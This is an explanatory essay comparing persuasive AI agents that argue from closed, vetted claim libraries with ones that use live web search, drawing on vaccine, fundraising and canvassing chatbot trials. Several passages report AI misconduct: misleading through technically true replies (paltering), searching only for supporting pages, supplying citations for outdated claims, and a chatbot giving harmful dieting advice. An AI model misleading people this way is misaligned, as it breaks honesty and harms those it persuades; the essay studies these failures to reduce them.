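# Closed argument libraries and open retrieval in persuasive AI agents

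## Where a persuasive agent's claims come from

A persuasive agent is an AI system that an operator deploys to move people towards a position or action the operator has chosen. Persuasion has its usual sense from psychology and political science. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) defines it as communication intended to change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. The agent holds a conversation, usually by text, and responds to whatever the other person brings up. During the conversation it makes claims, for example that a vaccine is safe, that a judge ruled a certain way, or that a university has opened a new laboratory.

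Some operators give a persuasive agent a closed library, a fixed set of claims and arguments that someone checked in advance, and the agent may not make factual claims outside it. Others allow open retrieval, where the agent searches the live web during the conversation and builds its arguments from the results. Few people stop to verify a claim in the middle of a chat, so most of the checking happens before the conversation or not at all.

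### What operators use persuasive agents for

Some of the best-measured cases come from health campaigns. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, offered parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui Province a chatbot that answered questions about vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus responsible for almost all cervical cancer. After two weeks, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, against 1.8% of the 1,377 parents who had only the usual local promotion. Most of the 92 parents counted in the chatbot group had only made a booking, and 17 girls had received the injection.

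The company Givzey sells universities and charities a fundraising avatar, called a "virtual engagement officer", that writes to donors by text and email. Fifty institutions raised a total of $2 million with it between October 2024 and July 2025, according to the company's count in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025). Pulse 2.0's *Givzey* gives a later company figure of more than $20 million.

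Political canvassing with AI has grown quickly. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million voters in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and over 10,000 replied, as Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A Republican strategist explains in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over once the voter answers. By the end of October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a "growing number" of midterm campaigns were using AI this way.

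Researchers have also built agents to talk people out of conspiracy theories. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, in which Costello and colleagues had a language model hold personalised dialogues with 2,190 believers. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months.

### Language models, retrieval and hallucination

Most of these agents run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly. The model absorbs many facts in training, but it contains no list of them and no reliable record of where each one came from. "The model's memory" is shorthand for these absorbed facts.

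A hallucination is a statement by a model that neither its sources nor the facts support. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standard explanation with the example of invented references: training rewarded fluent text that looks like a citation, so the model produces such text whether or not the cited work exists. This does not require any intention to deceive.

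Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the common remedy. Before the model writes, a search program finds passages that match the user's message and adds them to the model's input, typically with an instruction to answer from them. The passages may come from a closed collection or from the open web. They give the model specific text to work from and give readers a source to compare the answer with. The model still retains what it learned in training, though, and it can misread a passage or add to it.

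People outside the system often cannot tell where an error came from. Matt Lusty, a Utah campaign consultant, told Deseret News (2026) that in 2024 he had asked ChatGPT whom to vote for as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate based on an endorsement from Donald Trump that the candidate did not have. The model may have invented the endorsement or taken it from a mistaken text, and a voter reading the reply could not tell which.

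### Six designs, from least freedom to most

*Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) sorts chatbots by how they produce a reply. Rule-based chatbots return predefined text, retrieval-based ones pick from stored sentences, and generative ones write their own. This classification is too coarse for judging honesty, because two generative agents can differ completely in who has looked at their claims. A finer ordering has six steps.

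The most restrictive design is a set of prewritten replies. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), a researcher in another room posed as a chatbot raising money for homeless animals and typed its answers strictly from a script. A script lets a responsible person check every sentence exactly as the user will read it, but it has no prepared answer to questions the scriptwriter did not foresee.

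Selecting replies from an argument graph is a somewhat looser method. The graph maps arguments and counterarguments and records which one answers which, and the program searches it for an argument that meets the user's objection. Castagna and colleagues list eight projects on chatbots built to persuade, on subjects from meat eating to nuclear energy, and all eight draw their replies from stored text. Whether anyone has checked that text depends on how the graph was filled. Researchers may write the arguments by hand, but they may also extract them from documents or collect them from the public, and arguments can be stored without being verified.

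The next step is to keep the collection closed but let the model choose the wording. In Hou and colleagues' chatbot, GPT-4 wrote replies from a database drawn only from health authorities such as the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. Public health experts verified each item in the database, and six health professionals and 20 parents then tried the chatbot for two weeks before the trial. Parents in the trial still read replies that nobody had checked beforehand.

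Givzey's fundraising agent at the Illinois Institute of Technology, named Scarlet, also may use only approved material and does not search the web. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Susan Lewers, who runs major gifts there, therefore lets it write to donors without reading the messages first. Vezner writes in *Illinois Tech a Frontrunner in AI Fundraising* that the material includes the university's website, LinkedIn account and marketing communications. "Approved" is a loose term here, because someone cleared all of this for publication at some point but may not have checked that it is true today. At William & Mary, another Givzey client, the agent answered an alumnus's question with a three-year-old video that the staff had forgotten they had. The staff were delighted, but the agent would retrieve a three-year-old statistic just as readily.

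Convos, which made the Wisconsin canvassing bot, told Wisconsin Public Radio that it relied solely on data from Defend Our Courts. Deseret News describes the product as "trained entirely" on a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points. This probably means that Convos supplies campaign text to a general model, since a campaign website has far too little text to train a fluent language model from scratch. The collection is closed, but it raises a different worry because the people who chose its contents also wanted the votes. They have strong reason to remove false claims that could embarrass them, but much less reason to add true ones that help the opponent.

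In the fourth design, the agent searches only websites that the operator has approved, such as those of a national health service and the World Health Organization. The operator has checked the publishers but not the individual pages. The publishers' editors have presumably checked the pages, but they can change them after the operator approves the site. Nobody has reviewed which passages the agent picks or how it words the result.

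An agent that searches the open web is not limited to a fixed list of arguments. It can answer almost anything, including questions about last week's news, but the only person who may have checked a claim is whoever wrote the page, who could be a careful epidemiologist or someone selling supplements. Search engines try to favour reliable sites, but a high rank does not mean that anyone has verified the sentence the agent uses.

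An agent that works only from the model's memory has no source text to check its claims against. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this design on 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They instructed GPT-4o to encourage HPV vaccination and told it each parent's main reason for holding back, but gave it no script or further data. Whether this design is freer than open search is debatable, since a model without a search tool cannot pick up a new falsehood from a web page. It comes last because its claims have no identifiable source.

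The same trial happens to compare unchecked text with checked text. Some parents read government leaflets of 589 to 680 words, while the chatbot in its default style improvised an average of 821 words for each parent. Compared with parents who saw nothing, the leaflets raised the intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, the default chatbot by 0.48, and a version with shorter replies by 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect. In this trial, then, the chatbot's freedom to improvise did not make it more persuasive than the leaflets, but the two differ in much besides checking, so the result is little evidence of how vetting itself affects persuasion.

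### An invented case: the HPV agent

Suppose a health service deploys an agent to exchange messages with parents who are hesitant about HPV vaccination. The agent has a library of 60 vetted claims. A vetted claim is a statement that a responsible person has checked against evidence and approved, with a date and a source. Here that person is a clinician on the health service's staff. The agent can greet parents, ask questions and express sympathy in its own words, but every factual claim it makes must come from the library.

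The health service also builds a search version of the agent, with the same language model and goal, to talk to the same kind of parent. The only difference is that this version searches the live web at each turn and bases its claims on what it finds.

Parents' questions give some idea of what 60 claims would have to cover. Two experts working with Hou and colleagues sorted all 16,950 questions that parents put to the Chinese chatbot. Safety and side effects accounted for 23.8% of them, and age and eligibility for 13.2%. Parents also asked about the types of vaccine, the cost, and where and when to get it. If the health service divided its library in the same proportions, about 14 claims would deal with safety and 8 with eligibility. The typical parent asked 12 questions, but one asked 139. Some answers, such as which clinic has the vaccine in stock this week, go out of date faster than a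 clinician can re-approve them, so the search version has a clear advantage for those questions.

### Three things "honest" can mean

People who call such an agent honest may mean that each claim it makes is true. They may mean that each claim has citation support, so that the cited page contains what the sentence citing it asserts. Or they may mean that the net impression, which is what a reasonable listener comes to believe from the whole conversation, is fair. An agent can meet any one of these standards while failing another.

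Say a mother asks the HPV agent whether her daughter, once vaccinated, can skip cervical screening as an adult. Vaccination prevents about 90% of HPV-associated cancers, the figure that Sehgal and colleagues give. Health services still advise vaccinated women to attend screening, because the vaccine does not protect against every cancer-causing type of the virus. Four replies are possible:

- The agent gives the 90% figure and links to the clinic's booking page. The claim is true, and the source does not support it.
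- The agent replies that vaccinated women no longer need screening, and links to a wellness blog that makes exactly this claim. The citation is accurate and the claim is false.
- The agent gives the 90% figure with a link to the right page, then offers an appointment. Everything in the reply is true and supported, and the mother concludes that her daughter can skip screening. (Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering.)
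- The agent misstates the figure as 95% and cites nothing, but explains that some risk remains and that screening still matters. One claim is false and none has a source, yet she comes away with roughly the right picture.

A clinician who approves the 60 claims one at a time can keep the blog's error out of the library and attach the right source to the 90% figure. The appointment reply is harder to prevent this way, because the problem is what the agent left out when answering a particular question.

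Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions. They define deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, so they can count misleading text without first settling whether a model can intend anything. They separate fabrication from omission, and both from pragmatic distortion, which covers technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. Misrepresenting a source is a separate category, which includes using real citations out of context. All 50 of the AI benchmarks they surveyed tested for fabrication, but only 18% tested for omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main subject, partly because testing for it requires judging what a reader would infer, not just comparing a sentence with the facts.

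## Arguing from a fixed library of vetted claims

The clinician who approves the HPV agent's 60 claims needs to know which worries those claims must address. Before an agent with a closed library talks to anyone, someone therefore has to collect the objections people are likely to raise, find and check a reply to each, and link each objection to its reply so that a program can fetch it during the conversation. Much of the published work on these steps comes from Lisa Chalaguine, Anthony Hunter and their colleagues at University College London, who built a series of persuasive chatbots between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

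### Collecting objections and replies

Articles about vaccine refusal list people's reasons, but rarely in words that a user would type. In the PyCon DE talk *Can ChatGPT convince you to get a COVID19 vaccine?*, Chalaguine gives the example of reports that healthy people did not think they were susceptible to COVID-19. Such a person would tell a chatbot something more like "I'm young and have no pre-existing conditions, so I'll be fine".

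*Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) used a simple chatbot to collect everyday arguments. The chatbot asked women who exercised for less than 150 minutes a week why they did not do more, what they would advise a friend with the same problem, and why they were not following that advice themselves. The advice serves as a reply to the woman's objection, and her reason for not following it is a new objection. The researchers recruited 170 women, discarded 28 conversations, and kept 284 pairs of objection and reply. Ten of the discarded conversations mentioned conditions such as depression or scoliosis, which the researchers thought called for a professional.

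A library can hold far fewer replies than there are ways of wording an objection if similar objections can share a reply. The team tested this by grouping similar objections, swapping the replies within each group and asking other women whether the swapped replies were suitable. About 80% of the swapped replies were approved by at least half the judges. Replies that gave bad advice were still judged unsuitable after being swapped. One student, who said she was too busy and tired from university work, had suggested joining a sports team with a friend, and on average only 17.5% of judges accepted this as an answer to similar objections.

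### Checking the replies

Crowdsourcing finds replies that people like, but these may be false. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) collected counterarguments from meat eaters and vegetarians for a chatbot that argued for eating less meat. They kept the ones that got the most votes for communicating their message. The resulting list was closed, but they did not check whether its arguments were true, and they warn that popular ones "might contain wrong information". One sample argument describes most processed meats as "loaded with artificial chemicals" that might be bad for the body. A dietitian vetting that argument would have to ask which chemicals, in what amounts and with what evidence of harm, and would probably approve a different sentence.

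The London team crowdsourced only the objections for their COVID-19 vaccine bot, and wrote the replies with a health professional who checked them. The same approach makes sense for the HPV agent, since parents know best what worries them but a clinician can better judge whether those worries are justified. Each entry in the HPV agent's library would also list the objections it answers.

### Linking them in an argument graph

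The links form an argument graph. Castagna and colleagues set out the standard formal treatment, in which the graph consists of a set of arguments and a list of pairs (X, Y) where X attacks Y. A set of arguments defends Y if, for every argument that attacks Y, some member of the set attacks that attacker.

Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, illustrate the idea with university fees in Britain. The bot's position is that universities need the fees to keep running. Two objections are that the government should pay and that high fees shut out students from poorer families. A fourth argument, that taxes would rise even for people who never go to university, answers the first objection. With only these four arguments in the graph, the bot's position is undefended because nothing answers the second objection. If the operator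 adds a reply about student loans, the position becomes defended, whether or not the reply is true.

An operator can therefore use the graph to find objections that still lack an answer. The graph cannot show that an answer is correct, and a false claim passes the formal test if nobody has raised an objection to it.

The team's full graph on fees contained 1,288 crowdsourced arguments on five levels, with about three counterarguments to each. The COVID-19 graph was much simpler because people who received a reply about side effects seldom disputed it and instead moved on to another worry, such as long-term effects. Chalaguine and her colleagues used only one level of concerns about the bot's position, seven at first, with two to four replies to each.

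### Matching a message to the graph

Users type freely, so the program must work out which stored objection a message resembles. The usual method turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares the directions of two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths, so a long message does not score higher just for being long. Two texts whose vectors point the same way score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

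In the simplest version, each entry counts how often a word occurs. "The vaccine is safe" and "the vaccine is not safe" share four words, so the top of the fraction is 4, the lengths are √4 and √5, and the similarity is about 0.89, even though the sentences contradict each other. "Will the jab make her ill" and "I am worried about side effects" share no words and score 0, although a parent could mean the same thing by both. Sentence vectors come from a neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They largely fix the problem with paraphrases, but a sentence and its negation can still get similar vectors.

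The program then takes the stored objection with the highest score, usually only if that score exceeds a threshold. A high threshold leaves more messages without a match, while a low one leads the bot to answer things the user did not say. Some users of the COVID-19 bot complained that it had misread them, though that bot used no similarity score. Because people's reasons were so alike, the team trained a small classifier on word counts to assign each message to a concern, and the bot gave one of the replies stored under that concern.

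An operator today could have a language model read the message and return the number of a library entry. The model might pick the wrong entry, but it cannot add a new claim if the program prints only the stored text.

### Choosing the reply by the user's concern

A library may hold several replies to the same objection, and the London studies suggest that the choice between them matters a good deal. The meat bot first asked each user whether health or the environment concerned them more. One version then gave 12 arguments on that concern, while a baseline version mixed arguments on both. With 50 people per version, 28 became more willing to cut down on meat after the matched arguments and 12 after the mixture. In a deliberately irritating variant, which asked "Why do you eat meat then?" whenever the user agreed, the figures were 22 and 8. Across both variants, ten people who got the mixture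 became less willing, and nobody who got matched arguments did.

In the plain variant, people disagreed with about 3.5 of the 12 arguments whichever version they used. They seem to have accepted the arguments that didn't address their concern but not cared about them.

The fees bot inferred which of five concerns, such as student finance or fairness, each of the user's messages expressed. Of the 50 people who chatted with this version, 23 moved towards keeping fees, compared with 4 of the 50 who chatted with a version that picked counterarguments at random. That difference is large for a field in which tailoring messages to the individual usually adds little. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the groups were small and people reported their views on a five-point scale immediately after the chat. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) extends the approach by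 modelling the user's beliefs as well as their concerns.

### When nothing in the library fits

When an objection matched nothing in their library, the London bots replied with a default argument, a general point in favour of the bot's position. One user told the COVID-19 bot that a friend's mother had been vaccinated and caught COVID anyway. The bot had no entry for this and replied that "despite that", herd immunity would let everyone travel and see friends again. Chalaguine defends the method on the grounds that people do the same in conversation when they run out of counterarguments. That is true, but the reply did not address the user's fair question about how well the vaccine works.

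Users may not notice how often the bot falls back on default arguments. In an average chat, the fees bot gave 12 arguments, 7 of them defaults and 5 from the graph. Only 4 of the 100 participants called its arguments irrelevant, but just 23 felt that it had addressed all their points.

The better fallback for an agent that is supposed to be honest is to admit that it has no checked answer and pass the question to a person. The HPV agent could offer a call from a nurse and add the question to a list for the clinician. This takes staff time, and some parents who would have stayed for a quick reply will leave.

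In the discussion after her talk, Chalaguine suggested another fallback: use the prepared answers for common worries and let ChatGPT handle the rest. This would cover almost every worry, but people with unusual questions would get unchecked answers. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa gave dieting advice after its vendor added AI-generated replies to a scripted program.

### Vaccine chatbots with prepared answers

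The London COVID-19 bot covered 7 concerns at the start of its trial and about 20 by the end. The team recruited 300 people who were undecided about vaccination or unlikely to get vaccinated. Of the 240 who chatted with the bot, 20% moved towards vaccination and nobody moved away from it. The other 60 read a static web page of arguments. A few of them moved from opposed to neutral, but none became favourable. The bot is one of the designs that select stored replies from an argument graph. It could argue but not answer questions, which Chalaguine regards as a serious limitation because many hesitant people mainly want information.

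Sacha Altay and colleagues in France built a bot that only answered questions. Users picked from menus, so the bot didn't need to match questions to answers and was close to a pure script. Each answer led to follow-up questions. The library held 51 questions and answers, which CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* describes as prepared from scientific sources and approved by vaccine specialists. Users could also pick "Why should I trust you?" and read who had funded the work.

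Among the 338 people who used the chatbot, the number with positive attitudes to the vaccine rose from 145 to 199, and the number refusing vaccination fell from 123 to 99. Attitudes hardly changed in a comparison group of 305 people who had read only a 93-word text. One to two weeks later the two groups no longer differed, according to The Communication Initiative's *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines*. The researchers favour the explanation that news coverage had meanwhile persuaded the comparison group too, but they could not rule out that the effect had faded.

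Because the comparison text was so short, the French trial could not separate the effect of choosing one's questions from the effect of reading more. Brand and Stafford (2022) separated the two in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*. They rearranged the French answers into 20 dialogues of 200 to 500 words and recruited 716 British adults who had described themselves as against the vaccines or neutral. Everyone read four dialogues. Half chose which four, and the rest were given four at random. The share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 53% to 44% overall, and choosing the dialogues made no difference.

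This may not contradict the London results on concerns. Brand and Stafford drew each of a reader's four dialogues from a different one of five main topics, so even a reader given dialogues at random probably came across whatever bothered them most. A bot that sends one or two sentences at a time has to address the right concern quickly. Brand and Stafford also point to an earlier experiment on genetically modified food, in which a chatbot did no better than a page that showed all the counterarguments at once. The HPV leaflets that Sehgal and colleagues tested against GPT-4o fit the same pattern, since their fixed official text worked without any matching. For a small library, showing people all of it is a serious alternative to building an agent.

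Hou and colleagues ran the largest recent trial of approved content. Besides the rise in vaccinations and bookings, 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the comparison group. The chatbot group's scores on a ten-point test of HPV knowledge and rumour-spotting rose from 6.3 to 7.1, while the comparison group's barely changed. Stated willingness to vaccinate did not differ significantly between the groups. About three-quarters of the parents were willing at the start, so the chatbot may mostly have prompted willing parents to act.

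According to the trial's registry entry, copied in Tundra Space's *Evaluation of Vaccine Chatbot on HPV Vaccine Awareness and Vaccination*, parents would receive "validated answers", but the experts had validated only the database that GPT-4 used to write them.

Chalaguine later ran a small test of how much persuasive force an operator gives up by sticking to prepared text. She took ten conversations from the COVID-19 trial, had ChatGPT write new replies to the same user messages, and asked about 100 people per conversation to rate how convincing the replies were. The prepared replies scored 3.68 out of 5 on average and ChatGPT's 3.63, which is practically a tie. But she left out conversations in which the bot quickly used up its defaults, where a fixed library performs worst, and she asked ChatGPT to keep its replies short. The result is weak evidence about current models and about conversations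 that stray from the common worries.

### Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater combined prepared arguments with a very large fixed collection of text. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, on whether governments should subsidise preschools. It had 15 minutes to prepare and no internet connection. Natarajan won the audience vote.

The system drew on about 400 million newspaper articles and a much smaller set of general arguments that people had written in advance for recurring kinds of debate. It searched the articles for sentences that made a claim or gave evidence about the motion, and sorted them into support and opposition. If the motion proposed a ban, for example, the system could use a prepared argument that bans create black markets. It also predicted claims the opponent might make, checked the opponent's speech for them and answered the ones it detected.

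Castagna and colleagues class Project Debater as a retrieval-based system with a semi-open domain, meaning it could handle many subjects but not all. On the range from scripts to unaided memory, its prepared arguments belong with the argument graphs. Its newspaper collection is harder to place because it was closed and, unlike an approved website, could not change overnight, but nobody can vet 400 million articles claim by claim. An operator who advertises a "fixed knowledge base" may mean a collection like this one, so it is worth asking whether anyone has read its contents.

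Vetting the claims in a library does not prevent bad wording. *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) compared a bot that used stored arguments with one that drew on Wikipedia. In a conversation about COVID-19 vaccination, the Wikipedia bot equated shingles with the common cold and traced the typhoid vaccine to a bacterium called "Streptococcus aureus", a name that combines two groups of bacteria, neither of which causes typhoid. The bot with stored arguments asked another participant for an opinion "of some Covid-19 vaccines will contain adjuvants" (ingredients that strengthen the immune response). The program broke the grammar by pasting a stored sentence into a question, but the claim is true.

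### How much a library can cover

The main objection to closed libraries is that people's reasons are too varied for any list. Reasons depend on a person's family, health, money and past experience, so a parent who finally says what worries her may get a stock reply to a different concern. If this happens often, the agent is tiresome at best, and the operator will be tempted to loosen the rule that it use only vetted claims.

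An operator can measure how often this happens by estimating coverage, the share of users' questions and objections for which the library holds a fitting reply. Two people can read a random sample of real messages and judge, for each one, whether any entry would answer it. They should not see what the program chose, because they would then confuse gaps in the library with matching failures, which have different remedies. If the library covers 90% of messages and the program finds the right entry for 85% of those, about 77% of messages get a fitting reply.

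The meat study gives the clearest evidence that a few reasons account for most of what people say. Forty meat eaters gave 111 reasons, and six arguments accounted for 81 of them, or 73%. Versions of "It tastes good" alone made up 40. The other 30 reasons were less varied than the 73% figure suggests, because the clustering program failed to group "I was brought up eating meat" with "our parents always gave us meat".

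Reasons for not exercising were more scattered. The program could group only 131 of the 284 (46%), and it did worst with women who had no children and were not students. Again, the software caused some of the failures by losing negations and missing synonyms, so the reasons had more in common than the 46% figure suggests. For COVID-19 vaccines, seven concerns were enough to start with, and 240 conversations brought the list to only about 20. Libraries for other vaccines could start from the taxonomy in Lewandowsky's *Anti-Vaccination Arguments*, which also presents a machine-learning model.

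The objection is weak when applied to topics, because a few dozen entries probably cover most of those that people raise about a vaccine. It is stronger when applied to particular questions. A general reply on safety answers "Is it safe?" but not "Is it safe for my daughter, who has epilepsy?", though both are on the same topic. Wrong answers to uncommon questions can also do the most harm, as the London researchers recognised when they removed the conversations about medical conditions. None of these percentages measures how often experts judged the replies adequate, which is what an operator would need to know.

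A library that covers most questions can still leave gaps in many conversations. The typical parent in the Chinese trial asked 12 questions. If a library covers 90% of questions and the gaps fall at random, the chance that it covers all 12 is 0.9^12, or about 28%. At 98% coverage, the chance is 78%. Most conversations will therefore include at least one question that a reasonably good library doesn't cover, and how the agent handles those questions matters as much as the library's size.

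### Keeping the library up to date

A reviewer who approves a claim judges it to be true at the time, but it can later become outdated. Brand and Stafford reused the French COVID-19 answers about five months after the original trial. They had to revise them, partly because of news about blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, and then had an epidemiologist check them again. The London bot's claim about herd immunity also became outdated, because within a year the Omicron variant was infecting large numbers of vaccinated people.

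The share of stale claims depends on how quickly claims go out of date and how often someone reviews them. Suppose 10% of claims go out of date each year, at a steady pace, and each review corrects every stale claim. With annual review, the stale share climbs from zero just after a review to 10% just before the next one, so it averages about 5%. With quarterly review, it climbs only to 2.5% and averages about 1.25%. The average is roughly half the yearly rate times the number of years between reviews.

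A 5% staleness rate means that three of the 60 claims in the HPV agent's library are stale at a typical moment. If a parent hears 12 claims drawn at random, the chance that at least one is stale is about 46% under annual review and 14% under quarterly review. Quarterly review requires 240 checks a year instead of 60. At 15 minutes each, the 240 checks take 60 hours of a clinician's time.

Reviewing every claim equally often wastes some of those hours. Suppose ten of the 60 claims concern prices, clinics and eligibility, and half of those ten go out of date each year, compared with only 2% of the other 50. The overall rate is still 10%. If the clinician checks the ten every month and the rest once a year, the average stale share is about 1.2%, slightly lower than with quarterly review of every claim, and the clinician makes 170 checks a year instead of 240. This schedule still misses sudden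 news, such as a safety alert that makes several claims wrong at once, so someone also needs the authority to withdraw claims between reviews.

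## Arguing from live search, and how retrieval produces false statements

An outdated entry stays in a closed library until someone reviews it. An agent with open retrieval can use a correction as soon as it appears online, which is a strong reason to let agents search.

### What search gains

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, measured this gain on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club, a company's chief executive or a clause on a drug label. They gave each model a claim containing either the old or the new value and asked whether it was accurate. Excluding claims they declined to judge, the models were right 46% to 58% of the time without search, about the same as guessing. When every model could search the same fixed list of ten results, accuracy rose by 27 to 42 points, to between 77% and 94%.

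By a rough calculation, live search would leave fewer stale claims than the HPV agent's library. The calculation again assumes that 10% of claims go out of date each year, and that the model's training ended a year ago. Models in the study that searched still gave the old value in 1.3% to 6.4% of cases, depending on how they read the results. If that happens with the 10% of claims that have changed, at most about 0.6% of all claims are stale, compared with an average of 5% for the library with annual review and 1.25% with quarterly review.

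The calculation makes search look better than it is, though. Each fact in the study had a definite new value that someone had published, and the researchers made sure the list always included the page establishing it. In 62 of 223 cases, they had to insert that page because the search engine had not ranked it in the top ten.

### One turn of a searching agent

Suppose a father asks the search version of the HPV agent how long the vaccine's protection lasts. The agent writes a query and receives a ranked list of pages, each with a snippet (the few lines of text a search engine shows under a link). It reads the snippets or opens some of the pages, selects what to use and writes a reply. Each of these steps can introduce an error.

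A search query can leave out an important detail or include a mistaken assumption. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three versions of an OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name together with "CEO" and "leadership", received 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed that he was, citing an old article on the company's site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss in March, and a query without Chriss's name might well have found him.

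Ranking depends heavily on how well a page matches the query. A clinic's advertisement promising "protection for life" matches the father's question about as well as a health agency's page does. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, says that retrieval in general scores whether a passage is on topic, so a misleading passage can rank as high as a truthful one.

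The agent must then decide how much to read. Under its own live search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases. With the fixed list, this share ranged from 2.6% for one model to 76% for the smallest. Answers from snippets alone were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% when the model opened a page without citing it and 1.3% when it opened and cited one. The difference was largest in sports, where the open-weight models gave the old club in 20.2% of answers from snippets. Snippets about these players contained the old club in 70% of cases and the new one in 72%, so a model that read only snippets was often given both.

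Part of the gap probably reflects which models skip pages, since the smallest model skipped them most and also gave the least accurate answers. A second experiment measures the effect of reading more directly. The researchers took 50 outdated claims that named an athlete's former club and put the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. Google's gemma-4-31b had endorsed 14 of the 50 when it had to find the page itself, and it endorsed none when the page was in the prompt. The smallest model's endorsements fell less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

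Snippets are particularly inadequate for medical details. They contained the new clause for only five of 62 changes to drug labels, so an agent that answers questions about side effects has to open the label.

When the agent selects passages from the pages it has opened, it can easily lose a qualification. For example, it may shorten "protection has lasted for as long as researchers have followed the women in the trial" to "protection has lasted". Retrieving more text doesn't reliably help. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) report in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that longer contexts also bring in irrelevant material that makes answers worse.

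Retrieving too little text can disable a common safeguard, which flags an answer as doubtful when the model assigned low probability to its own words. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, found that small models given only the top-ranked passage could assign high probability to answers that the passage did not support. In the worst cases, the safeguard rated unsupported answers as less doubtful than supported ones. Adding a second passage largely corrected this.

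Finally, the model writes the reply, which may contradict the evidence it has just read. Walters and colleagues gave three open-weight models a short list of notes that named a player's old club, followed by the player's current Wikipedia page. They then estimated which club was the more likely answer at each of the successive layers in which a model processes text. In failures by two of the models, the new club was typically more likely for some layers, but the old one became more likely in the final layers. An operator who leaves an outdated talking point in the agent's instructions creates a similar conflict, and the agent may find the correction but still repeat the talking point. In a related test, repeating the whole task after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failures.

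These results come mostly from small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may read more carefully. But most prompts required the model to end with a fixed verdict such as "accurate" or "cannot verify", whereas a persuasive agent writes free prose. In a check without search, requiring a verdict reduced Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points compared with free prose.

### Queries that look only for support

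An agent that has to defend a position has a reason to use biased search queries. The HPV agent's job is to encourage vaccination, so it may search for "HPV vaccine lifelong protection" instead of the neutral query "how long does HPV vaccine protection last". Regulators first licensed the vaccine in 2006, so nobody can yet have measured lifelong protection. Some pages will include the claim that protection is lifelong anyway, and the first query is more likely to return them.

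Finding such a page says very little about whether the claim is true. Suppose the web has 500 pages on a subject, and each has a 1% chance of supporting a particular false claim, independently of the others. The chance that at least one page supports it is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

For a true claim the chance is practically 100%. An agent that searches for support will therefore almost always find some, whether or not the claim is true, so finding it should raise the odds that the claim is true by a factor of only about 1.007. Even if the agent opens the page, reports it accurately and links to it, the father can't know which pages the search left out.

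There seems to be no published measurement of how often persuasive agents search this way, but two tests by Walters and colleagues measured similar behavior. In the first, they gave models a short fact sheet about a person or a drug, with one outdated line. When asked whether the sheet was accurate, the models failed to identify the outdated line in 143 of 1,045 cases (14%). When asked only for sources, they never flagged it in 129 of 498 cases (26%). Six of the seven model configurations did worse when asked only for sources. In the second test, the researchers asked for a citation to support an outdated claim, and the models supplied one instead of refusing in 48 of 311 cases.

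Failing to volunteer a correction is a milder fault than giving a wrong verdict, and the models had not been told to persuade anyone. But an agent that decides what to argue and then searches for support is doing something much closer to the second task than the first.

An operator can require a neutral query, or a second query for the opposite claim, such as "HPV vaccine protection waning". The extra search takes more time and money, and the same model whose task is to win the argument must still weigh the two sets of results.

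### Retrieval-induced hallucination

A retrieval-induced hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model would not have made without the retrieved text. The simplest kind occurs when a page is wrong and the model repeats it. The model may also answer a question from a page that is accurate but does not contain the answer, when it would have replied that it did not know if it had found nothing. Or it may combine true statements from two pages into a false one, for example by attributing one vaccine's trial results to another.

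To identify such an error, a researcher has to ask the model the same question with and without the retrieved text. Average accuracy can hide these errors because it rises whenever retrieval corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

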